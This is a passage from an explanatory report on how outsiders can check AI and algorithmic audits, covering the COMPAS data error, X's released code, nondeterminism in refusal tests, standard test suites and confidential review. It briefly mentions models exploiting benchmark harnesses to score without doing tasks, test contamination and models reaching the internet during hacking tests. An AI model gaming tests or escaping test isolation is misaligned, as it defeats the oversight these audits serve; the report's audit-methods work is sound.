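White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 ≈ 0.23

Even if *v* and *m* had been identical for the two groups, the first term alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Readers could confirm both sides' figures by recomputing them, but that would not settle which kind of equality a court should want. It also would not show how well arrests measure crime, which matters if the police watch some groups more closely than others.

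### The error in ProPublica's sample

Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) found a mistake that both sides had missed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* plots the number of people in the sample by COMPAS screening date, with reoffenders and non-reoffenders on separate graphs. ProPublica's criminal records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped the people screened after that date who did not reoffend, but it had kept 998 who did.

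ProPublica mistakenly kept people if it had observed them for two years *or* if they had reoffended within two years, so everyone in the sample with a late screening date was a reoffender. Removing the 998 lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| Measure | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
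| People in the sample | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved correct | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still held. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the mistake did not affect them. The share of reoffenders rated low risk barely changed, because the 998 extra reoffenders had nearly the same mix of scores as the others.

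The correction did change how much a judge can learn from a higher-risk rating. The share of people with that rating who did not reoffend was 39% in the original sample and 48% in the corrected one. The correction also slightly weakens Northpointe's claim that the rating meant the same for both groups, since the gap between the groups grows from about four percentage points to six. If there were no real difference, a gap as wide as the original would arise by chance about 5 times in 100, and a gap as wide as the corrected one about once in 100.

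Publishing the data made it possible to find the error, but nobody reported it for three years, even though the dataset had become perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Barenstein notes that both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had missed it. Most researchers used the files to try out new definitions of fairness and had little reason to check how ProPublica had built them. An audit package therefore needs someone whose job is to check it.

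Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, write that they could identify flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because its data and code were public. They could not examine COMPAS in the same way because the software remained secret. Its guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the violence score changes with age at a constant rate, but the Florida records did not fit that pattern. Northpointe replied that the equation was an informal description. Without the real formula, a defendant cannot tell whether a typing error has changed their score.

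Researchers are still using the Florida records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, a 2026 reanalysis, reports bias against Black and Hispanic people under three methods meant to isolate the effect of race.

### Twitter's image-cropping code

ProPublica could release its own work but not Northpointe's software. Twitter owned the system it audited, so in 2021 it could release both the audit and the software. The system chose which part of a photograph to show in a user's timeline, and users had complained that it preferred white faces. Twitter's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra found that it tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter published the code along with their results.

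Outsiders could therefore test for harms the company had not measured, as well as recompute its figures. Twitter offered prizes that summer for finding other harms, and the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, fed the model artificial faces that he had altered in small steps. The model favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter's published test had covered race and sex but not age or weight, so re-running it would have missed the preference for younger and slimmer faces. However, Twitter had less to lose than most firms would, because it was already moving away from automatic cropping.

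### How often shared code works

Many researchers do not share their code, and shared code often fails to reproduce the published results. In *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg (2026) asked corresponding authors for the code behind 1,206 articles based on the European Social Survey. About 35% supplied it. The team then picked 100 of the articles with code at random and tried to reproduce their 699 main results. They got the same numbers for 51%, different numbers for 26% and no usable result for 23%. If results without shared code are counted as not reproducible, only about 18% of published results were exactly reproducible.

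This should have been an easy test, because the survey data are public. The failures came mostly from missing, incomplete or poorly documented code. Differences in the numbers were usually minor and did not systematically favour stronger findings. An audit package that fails to run is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

The rate for AI audits could be better, because a firm could prepare its package when it publishes the audit, whereas Krähmer and colleagues asked for code that researchers had written for their own use, in some cases seven years earlier. It could also be worse, because re-running an AI test is harder than repeating a statistical analysis of a fixed survey, and a firm with something to hide may prefer a package that nobody can get to work.

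Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven AI papers that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. The sample is small, and researchers who share code may also be more careful in general. Success seemed to depend on how well the data was documented, but not on how well the code was. A firm with limited time should therefore release its code without tidying it and spend the time describing the data.

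Another remedy is to have someone outside the team run the package before publication. Krähmer and colleagues note that some leading journals employ data editors for this purpose. A regulator could do the same for hiring audits and return any package that did not reproduce the audit's table.

### Regenerating the figures or the records

Krähmer and colleagues reproduced results by regenerating published figures from stored survey answers. They did not interview anyone again, so their success rate does not show whether the interviewers did their job. Similarly, recomputing an impact ratio from stored rows does not show that the hiring tool produced those rows.

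In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Dong planted a fault in the records of each of 74 small scientific programs with correct results. In 49 cases, the report, results file and run log disagreed. In the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in all three. An automatic check that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 inconsistent cases and none of the 25 consistent ones.

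Rerunning the programs and comparing the output with the report missed only four faults, all involving values close to zero, where the change fell within the comparison's default tolerance. An AI model that read the files flagged 23 of the 25 consistent fabrications, usually by working out the right answer from the code, but it also flagged 12 of the 74 clean sets of files. Eight of those 12 flags pointed to real defects that Dong had not intended.

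The programs were short and Dong planted the faults, so the exact rates may not carry over to real audits. But in an audit of any size, tracing numbers back to their source cannot catch a forger who keeps the files consistent. Catching one takes a fresh run of the system or an independent calculation of what it should have produced. The AI model could do that calculation for a short program, but nobody can work out by hand how a chatbot would answer 500 requests.

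### What X's released code leaves out

A firm can also release a system's code without the parts that determine its behaviour. *A Code-Level Audit of X*, by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), examines the recommendation code that the social network X published in 2023 and updated in September 2025. The release has about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started with the timeline users see, traced each component back to its inputs, and set aside code that nothing calls.

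They found 13 points at which the working code depends on something that X did not release. The models that rank posts run as outside services. Grok, X's language model, can label posts as spam, violent or low quality, but its instructions and the definitions of the labels are missing. The code weights predictions of how a user will react to a post, such as by liking it or replying, and adds them up. All 30 weights are zero in the release, which would give every post the same total. X sets the real values elsewhere.

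Some of the code that X did release could mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in files from 2023 that the 2025 product no longer uses. They write that they would have reported on mechanisms X had already abandoned if they had not checked which code was reachable. The released code also goes out of date quickly. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy had received only two substantive updates since its first release.

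Even if X released everything, auditors would have to trust its claim that the published code is the code in use, unless X also supplied technical proof such as an attestation. Grok may also label the same post differently on a second run, so auditors would need the labels that X stored at the time as well as the model and its instructions.

Bekavac and Mayer name the disclosures that would close most of the gaps: the real settings, the language model's instructions and error rates, a list of the parts that actually run, and releases updated whenever the live product changes.

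### What a partial release still rules out

One reply to such criticism is that even a partial release limits what a firm can plausibly claim. X's code supports this to some extent. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" accounts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who did not, so X could hardly deny that it had written code to favour paying users. Those multipliers are gone or inactive in the 2025 version, but the ranking model still uses an account's paid status, and the release does not show what effect this has.

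A partial release also helps investigators make specific requests. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms. They can now ask X for the values of 30 named weights instead of asking in general terms how its algorithm works.

How much a release limits what a firm can claim about its system depends on which parts are missing. One rule that X published in full removes posts more than 48 hours old before ranking. If a user saw a week-old post in the timeline, X could still say that the post came from the video carousel, whose code it did not release. The missing weights leave X even more room. The code allows 22 of the 30 weights to take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so the release is consistent with X either rewarding replies heavily or penalizing them.

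The reply is stronger for audit records than for code. If the hiring vendor releases its 200 rows but not its tool, it commits itself to 200 specific decisions, each of which an employer or regulator can compare with the tool's logs. Publishing only an impact ratio of 0.8 commits the vendor to much less, because many different sets of decisions could produce that ratio.

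## Why do repeated tests give different scores, and what do standard test suites fix?

Even with the full audit package and access to the system, an outsider will seldom get exactly the published score. Suppose the chatbot refused 450 of 500 harmful requests in the developer's test but only 441 in the re-run. The outsider needs to know whether a gap of nine is normal or a sign of a problem.

### Random choices and rounding errors

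A language model writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chatbot may therefore refuse a borderline request in one run and answer it in the next.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same request often gets different replies even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most probable token and the replies should be identical. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

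The lab, an AI company, attributes most of the variation to *batching*. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same request may therefore get a different reply when the server is busy. According to the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

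A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how this affects test scores. They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero, on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One of their tests, MATH500, has 500 questions, the same as the number of requests in the chatbot test. On that test, the standard deviation of a model's score across the 12 set-ups was between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, and at most about 0.2 in a 32-bit format.

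If refusals varied as much as those scores, two honest runs on different hardware could differ by 2.3 to 4.4 points at the 95% level. Refusals may well vary less because they are often short, and an early difference has more room to grow in a mathematical solution. Scores on small tests are much less stable. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, one model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or nearly three problems.

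Engineers can remove most of this variation, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its repeatable mode, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. However, only whoever runs the server can turn on such a mode. Publishing the random seed isn't enough, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

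Making a score exactly repeatable does not make it more accurate. If the chatbot happened to refuse an unusual number of borderline requests in the first run, an exact re-run would give the same unrepresentative score.

### How far apart can two honest runs be?

Suppose the chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests in the long run, and two testers each draw their own sample of 500. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.34 points. The difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does, by a factor of √2, and 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors:

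1.96 × √2 × 1.34 ≈ 3.7 points

A re-run uses the same 500 requests, which removes the luck of which requests each tester drew. Suppose the chatbot always refuses 400 of them and refuses each of the other 100 half the time. The 400 add no variation. The number of refusals among the other 100 has a variance of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 in each run, so the difference between two runs has a variance of 50:

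1.96 × √50 / 500 ≈ 2.8 points

That is about 14 requests. A re-run with 441 refusals is therefore unsurprising, but one with 430 would need an explanation, because chance alone produces a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The tolerance depends on how the chatbot reaches its 90% refusal rate. If it always refuses 450 requests and never refuses the other 50, random sampling cannot change the total. If it refuses every request nine times in ten, the tolerance for a re-run returns to 3.7 points. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the tester sends each request several times and publishes the results for each request.

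Whether a model fails consistently or unpredictably also matters for safety. A developer can find and fix 50 requests that always get through. But if every request gets through one time in ten, a user who tries the same one ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly argues that an AI agent that fails on a known set of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, even if both have the same average score. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models.

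More trials narrow the tolerance, but mostly for re-runs. The table uses the chatbot with 100 borderline requests and assumes both testers run the same number of trials.

| Trials per request | Tolerance with the same 500 requests | Tolerance with a new sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |

When each tester uses new requests, scores vary with which requests were chosen, however often each one is repeated, so only a larger sample of requests helps much. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a statistical method for separating this variation from the variation between repeats of the same request. In AI 800-3, NIST applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks and also estimated how difficult each question was.

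A tolerance also gives a dishonest developer some room to inflate its scores. A developer that published 92% for a chatbot with a true rate of 90% would usually pass a check that allowed 2.8 points. Repeating the trials or looking at several tests together makes such inflation easier to detect. If a developer reports honestly, a re-run is about as likely to score above the published result as below it. Re-runs of ten different tests would all score below the published results by chance only about once in 1,000 times, so that pattern would point to inflated or selected scores, or to a change in the model.

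### Prompts, harnesses and AI judges

Running more trials does not reconcile two testers' scores if they ran different tests. Even a small change in how a prompt presents the task can change the score. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers do not give the size of this effect in points. It varies by model and prompt, so testers have to measure it for their own test by trying several wordings.

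Trying several wordings causes a problem if the tester reports the best one. *Best Practice* (2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends adjusting prompts on one set of items and reporting results on another that the tester has not looked at. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final test.

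That precaution makes the result less precise. A tester who used 375 of the 500 requests for adjustment would have 125 left, and two samples of 125 could differ by 7.4 points by chance. The network notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage, so a developer that plans to adjust its prompts should start with a larger set.

Testers can also use different harnesses. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported comparable scores for the same model, the scores differed by more than five points about half the time. The harness is only one possible cause of those gaps, and readers often cannot tell which cause applies. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored how fully 12 well-known papers described their tests. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the four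 on older kinds of tests. None of the eight fully disclosed a copy of the software environment that an outsider could identify and reuse. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and in one pass, so another reader might score them somewhat differently.

An AI judge adds errors that can push every score in the same direction. Suppose a judge labels 460 of a chatbot's 500 replies as refusals, or 92%. People then check a random 100 of the replies and find four that the judge wrongly counted as refusals and one refusal that it missed. The judge overcounted by three per 100, so the corrected estimate is 89%. But with only 100 checked replies, the correction could be off by about four points either way. Having people read all 500 replies is safer, and it is feasible for a test of this size.

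Reading the replies also catches faults that no correction would. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steered home buyers towards different areas by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people checking the raw data found invented content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

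### When the model changes or disappears

A developer can update a model without changing the name that customers see, and the update can affect scores far more than chance variation does. With the filters off, the two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested gave nearly opposite results. A tester who recorded only the model's name could have truthfully reported either result.

The same model can behave differently from one provider to another. Providers may compress a model to save memory or limit how much text it can read at once, and the network warns that this can materially change its capabilities. It advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps. This helps testers find a faulty set-up, but it can bias an audit, because a tester who looks for mistakes only when the scores disagree will tend to confirm the developer's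 figure. Testers can avoid this by making the comparison on a few practice items and fixing the set-up before they run the real test.

If a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer re-run the test. Stored replies then become more valuable, because outsiders can still rescore them. The judge model can also be withdrawn. NFHA calls this "endpoint volatility" and asks for documented plans to replace a judge model. For example, testers could have the old and new judges score the same stored replies before the old one is withdrawn, and publish the difference. Testers can avoid the problem by using a downloadable judge and keeping a copy.

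### What a requirement should ask for

If a law or contract required repeated tests to give identical scores, honest firms would fail. They would also be encouraged to run tests in a special repeatable mode that their customers never use. An exact match is fair to require only when a score is recomputed from the same records with the same formula, which must always give the same figure.

The requirement should set a tolerance for re-runs before anyone sees the results, and a wider one for tests with new items. To allow this, the developer would have to send each request several times and publish the result for each request. Besides the usual contents of an audit package, the network recommends recording which provider served the model and keeping full logs of the judge's decisions. It also recommends labelling each log as a practice run or a final one, which would help readers spot selective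 reporting.

A requirement with a pass mark also needs a rule for the margin of error. Suppose the minimum is a 90% refusal rate. If only the measured rate counts, a chatbot passes by refusing 450 of 500 requests. If the developer must instead show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, using the usual two-sided margin, the chatbot needs about 464 refusals. The first rule would pass about half of the chatbots whose true rate is exactly 90%, and some whose true rate is lower.

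### How a standard suite works

A *standard test suite* is a set of tests that many people run in the same way. It fixes the test items and scoring rules, and usually comes with a shared harness so that testers don't each write their own. Version numbers show which scores are comparable. In the network's recommended scheme, a change from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 means a significant redesign, a change to 1.1.0 means an addition or adjustment, and a change to 1.0.1 means a bug fix. A model that scored 90% on version 1.0.0 and 85% on version 2.0.0 would not necessarily have become worse.

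| Cause of disagreement | What a standard suite can do about it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of answers | Set the number of trials and the formula for the margin of error |
| Rounding errors | Very little, unless it also fixes the hardware and the serving software |
| Prompt format | Give every tester the same prompts |
| Harness differences | Supply the same code to everyone |
| AI judges | Name one judge and its version, which works until that judge disappears |
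| Changes to the model | Record the version, if the developer discloses it |

Using the same prompts for every model is not always fair, because one model may do badly with a prompt that suits another. The network therefore says that testers should always score replies in the same way, but may adapt the prompts if they want to know the most that each model can do. For the chatbot, a developer should keep the prompts fixed to measure how often ordinary users get harmful replies, but let them vary to find out what a determined attacker could achieve.

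A suite also makes some selective reporting visible. If it has ten parts and a developer publishes scores for only eight, readers can ask about the other two. But they still can't tell from the suite how many versions of the model the developer tried.

### Four suites compared

MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched the first full version of AILuminate in December 2024. AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to requests in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Inspect Evals is a library of tests for Inspect, a harness built by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute set up the library with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. HELM is a set of benchmarks and leaderboards from Stanford University. COMPL-AI, released in 2024 by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, links existing benchmarks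 to requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

| Suite | Coverage | Openness | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Harmful replies by chatbots | A sample of prompts is public, but the official test set is hidden | MLCommons, for official grades |
| Inspect Evals | Many separate tests of knowledge, coding, cyber skills, safety and more | Open code | Anyone |
| HELM | General ability, with separate editions for safety and other subjects | Open code, with published prompts and replies | Stanford for its leaderboards, and anyone with the code |
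| COMPL-AI | Benchmarks chosen to match parts of the EU AI Act, including fairness and robustness | Open code | Its creators for published results, and anyone with the code |

The suites help with different checks. HELM's published replies let a reader recompute a score without paying to run the model. Inspect Evals makes tests easy to re-run, but the developer still decides which tests to run and which results to publish. The developer does not run the test for an official AILuminate grade, but the public cannot repeat it on the hidden prompts. COMPL-AI turns broad legal terms into numbers, but a high score is not a legal finding that a model complies. None of the four can test whether a particular hiring tool disadvantages women among one employer's applicants.

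Wohnig and colleagues criticise HELM for depending on its curators and staying the same between releases. That stability also lets readers compare two models tested months apart.

### NIST's draft guidance

In the United States, the main official guidance on running such tests is still a draft. NIST released AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guidance has three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

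The draft already contains much of what is needed for the tolerance calculation. According to Princeton University, it names both sources of chance variation, the sampling of answers and the sampling of test items, and suggests that evaluators consider reporting results item by item. It treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers think the draft presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want the final version to make repeated runs a basic part of any test.

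NIST does not appear to have finished the document. The international network's guidance still referred to the initial draft in July, and a list of NIST updates showed no final version in early December, though the list may be incomplete. The agency has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced on November 24, is a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI.

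Neither AI 800-2 nor the international guidance fully covers refusal tests like the chatbot's. AI 800-2 focuses on what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. The international guidance explicitly excludes refusal testing and other tests of safeguards. A developer could still follow its advice on logs, trials and judges, but neither document describes what a good set of harmful requests looks like.

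### Training to the test

A developer that knows the 500 requests in a suite can train its chatbot to refuse those and little else. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a draft NIST framework warns that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. This problem is worse for popular suites, because more developers have a reason to improve their scores on them.

One response is to change a suite's questions. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing some questions in every round and publishing the retired ones so that outsiders can inspect them. LiveBench, a set of general tests, already adds new questions regularly. Another option is to hide the questions from developers, as NIST does in a voluntary testing programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

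New items make scores harder to compare over time. In the chatbot example, the tolerance rises from 2.8 points to 3.7 when all the requests change, and by more if the new ones are harder. A suite's maintainers can limit this by keeping some old items in each round and checking whether unchanged models score the same on the new items as on the old ones.

### Missing local uses

A general suite can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular setting. When NFHA tested models that recommend homes, it found that existing benchmarks could not detect discriminatory steering. NFHA argued that this was because nobody had designed them for that purpose, not because they were poorly built. NFHA and 17 other organisations asked NIST to support tests for housing, lending, employment and other fields, with separate results for each legally protected group.

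NIST has since published a partial answer, the draft framework AI 200-2. It was released in August 2026 and helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments closed on October 6.

A custom test fits the local use better but gives the firm more freedom to make the test easy, so registration and outside input on the choice of measures matter here too. If the firm also used a shared harness and reporting format, outsiders could re-run the test or check its records, but two employers' results might still not be comparable.

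### Measuring a concept badly

Even when everyone runs the same test in the same way, the test can measure the wrong thing. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, writes that audits of widely used agent benchmarks have frequently found flaws, including faulty checking programs and harnesses that a model can exploit to score without doing the task. Automatic scoring also favours qualities that a machine can score easily. For example, it is easier to score whether a model refused than whether it gave a safe and useful answer, so a suite may measure refusals and present the result as a measure of safe and useful answers.

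Researchers at Princeton University found that wrong answers in the scoring key of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, made agents look overconfident. An agent that solved a task and reported high confidence in its answer lost marks when the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks whose answers they had verified, almost every agent's score for predicting its own success improved.

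A mistake in a standard test suite affects everyone who uses it. But many people can also inspect the same items, and one correction can fix the test for all of them. If testers have kept their models' replies, the suite's maintainers can apply a corrected answer key to old results without running the models again. If the items themselves test the wrong thing, correcting the key does not help. The maintainers then have to write new items and check them against something outside the suite, such as whether models with higher refusal scores also give fewer harmful replies in real use.

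## How can results be checked when the tests or data should not be public?

One good reason to withhold part of an audit package is to keep developers from training on the test questions. Firms can also object that publication would help people misuse an AI system, reveal job applicants' personal information or give away trade secrets. Each objection applies to only some parts of the package, so the simplest remedy is usually to withhold those parts and publish the rest.

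### Contamination

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe contamination of benchmarks as widespread, and outsiders can rarely measure it for a particular model.

The simplest remedy is to split the test at random, publish one half and hide the other. Suppose a testing group does this with the 500 harmful requests, and the chatbot's developer trains on the 250 public ones. The chatbot then refuses all of those but only 200 of the hidden 250. Its overall score is 90%, but the 20-point gap between the halves reveals that training on the public requests inflated it. With halves of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about five points. Milder contamination could produce a gap smaller than that and go unnoticed.

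Outsiders cannot search the hidden half for faulty items or re-run it, so they have to trust whoever holds it. The hidden half also becomes less secret with use, because when a tester sends its requests to a chatbot on the developer's servers, the developer receives a copy. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the requests, but the tester has no easy way to check that it complies. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that testers as well as developers have information to protect.

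### Misuse of dangerous tests

Some tests are risky even when experts run them. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet while outside organisations were testing their hacking skills. In one, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. In another, the security testing company Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated from the internet. Publishing the complete set-up for such a test would let much less careful people run it.

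The objection is weaker for a refusal test, because a request for help with a crime usually contains no dangerous information. The risk is in the replies, mostly the 50 that the chatbot's developer did not count as refusals. The developer could withhold those 50 and publish the requests, the scoring instructions and the 450 replies counted as refusals. Outsiders would lose little, because any scoring error that raised the chatbot's score must be among the 450 published replies. Errors among the other 50 could only have lowered it. The developer would have to read the 450 replies before release, in case the scoring missed one that contains dangerous instructions.

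Requests that contain hazardous details need more protection. A developer can publish harmless examples and show the rest to a few experts, but readers can't tell whether the published examples are typical.

### Applicants' privacy

People can still be identified from hiring records after their names are removed. Suppose an employer releases 200 rows with each applicant's sex, race (in seven categories) and age (from 40 possible years), which allows 560 combinations. If applicants were spread evenly, about 70% would have a combination that no one else in the data shared, so a colleague who knew someone's age, sex and race could often find that person's score and whether they were rejected. Real applicants are not spread evenly, so members of small groups are easier to identify than members of large ones.

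Dropping age is the simplest remedy. It leaves 14 combinations, with an average of 14 people in each, and anyone can still recompute the impact ratio. But outsiders can no longer test for age bias, and the smallest groups may still have only one or two members.

An employer can also add random noise to published counts, so that nobody can infer one person's result from them. Suppose it selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and adds noise with a standard deviation of three people to each number selected. The standard error that this adds to the impact ratio is:

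√(0.03² + 0.8² × 0.03²) / 0.50 ≈ 0.08

When groups are small, the added noise could easily make a true ratio of 0.80 appear as 0.72 or 0.88, which makes the four-fifths rule too unreliable to use. With 10,000 people in each group, the same noise would shift the ratio by less than 0.001. Adding noise is therefore practical for large employers, but it doesn't work for the small groups that most need protection.

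Another option is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in the real ones. Outsiders can use them to find errors in the auditor's code but not to check the result, because no record corresponds to a real decision and a firm could generate records with whatever ratio it liked.

The most informative option is a secure data room, where approved outsiders analyse the real records on a controlled computer and take away only totals. Someone has to pay for the room and decide whom to admit, and everyone else has to rely on what the approved outsiders report.

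### Trade secrets

AI developers hold information that would help their rivals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want much more outside scrutiny of AI companies but accept that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential. They note that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to withhold material from everyone, since companies can limit who sees it.

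Publication is less risky for a hiring vendor because two hundred scores and decisions are unlikely to let a competitor copy its tool. The vendor can release those and the scoring code while keeping the model private, although the public then cannot re-run the tool.

The larger risk is that a firm will call a result secret because it is embarrassing. One safeguard is to let a reviewer compare the full report with the public one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). Readers therefore don't have to rely on Anthropic's judgment alone about what to withhold, though they still have to trust METR's.

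### A claim should shrink to fit the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn these remedies into a general rule for papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Public release is the default, and a developer that wants more secrecy has to justify it and may have to claim less.

| Tier | What the developer shares | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Test items, code, scoring rules, version identifiers and instructions for a re-run | An ordinary scientific claim |
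| Controlled | The same material, but only with a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for the redactions | A strong claim with qualifications |
| Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons why even confidential review is impossible | Background, but not a decision to release a model |

Suppose 400 of the chatbot's 500 requests concern ordinary crimes and the other 100 contain technical details about weapons. The chatbot refused 352 of the 400 (88%) and 98 of the 100. The developer can publish the 400. If a panel inspects the other 100, the developer can cite the overall refusal rate of 90%, with the panel's caveats, in favour of releasing the chatbot. If no outsider may see the 100, the developer can cite only the 88% on ordinary crimes in favour of release. It may still mention the 98%, but can't use it to argue that the safeguards against weapons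 requests are adequate.

The rule is harsh on an honest developer whose best evidence is too dangerous to share, but it gives that developer a reason to find reviewers it can trust. Under current practice, a developer can keep the evidence private and still make the full claim.

Even fully public evidence supports only a limited claim. Developers would still have to state which version they tested, whether its filters were on and what uncertainty remains. In an invented example from the paper, an AI judge disagrees with most human raters on about 8% of a sample, and the researchers have not allowed for this. At that rate, the judge would disagree on 40 of the chatbot's 500 replies. If it had wrongly counted all 40 as refusals, the true refusal rate would be 82%.

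### Capture, leakage and capacity

A confidential panel could become too close to the companies it reviews, because few people have the expertise and many of them have worked with AI developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would give members fixed three-year terms and bar them from judging a company that had funded them in the past 24 months or people they had written papers with in the past five years. The main text of their paper limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. An appendix also allows people from testing organisations, if no single developer supplies most of their organisation's funding. Staff of an organisation that gets 30% of its budget from each of three developers could therefore join, although they could not review those three.

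Panel members might also leak what they see. The proposal has them work in a secure environment that logs access and forbids local copies. This reduces the risk, but members could still remember secrets and disclose them, and the organisations that hold the material are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

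Capacity is the hardest problem of the three. Vishwarupe and colleagues would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle and estimate 40 to 60 hours of work on each, shared among five to seven people, or about one working day per person. Reading the chatbot's 500 replies once, at a minute each, would take just over eight hours. Reading the 2,400 test items in the invented example at the same rate would take 40 hours, which could use up all the time estimated for a paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the limit, present the panel as a pilot, and suggest spreading later reviews among several institutions.

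Developers do not submit system cards to NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers submit their most significant technical work there because peer review makes it more credible. The rule would still not cover a card like OpenAI's, but regulators and customers could apply the same rule when they read one.

### Assessors inside AI companies

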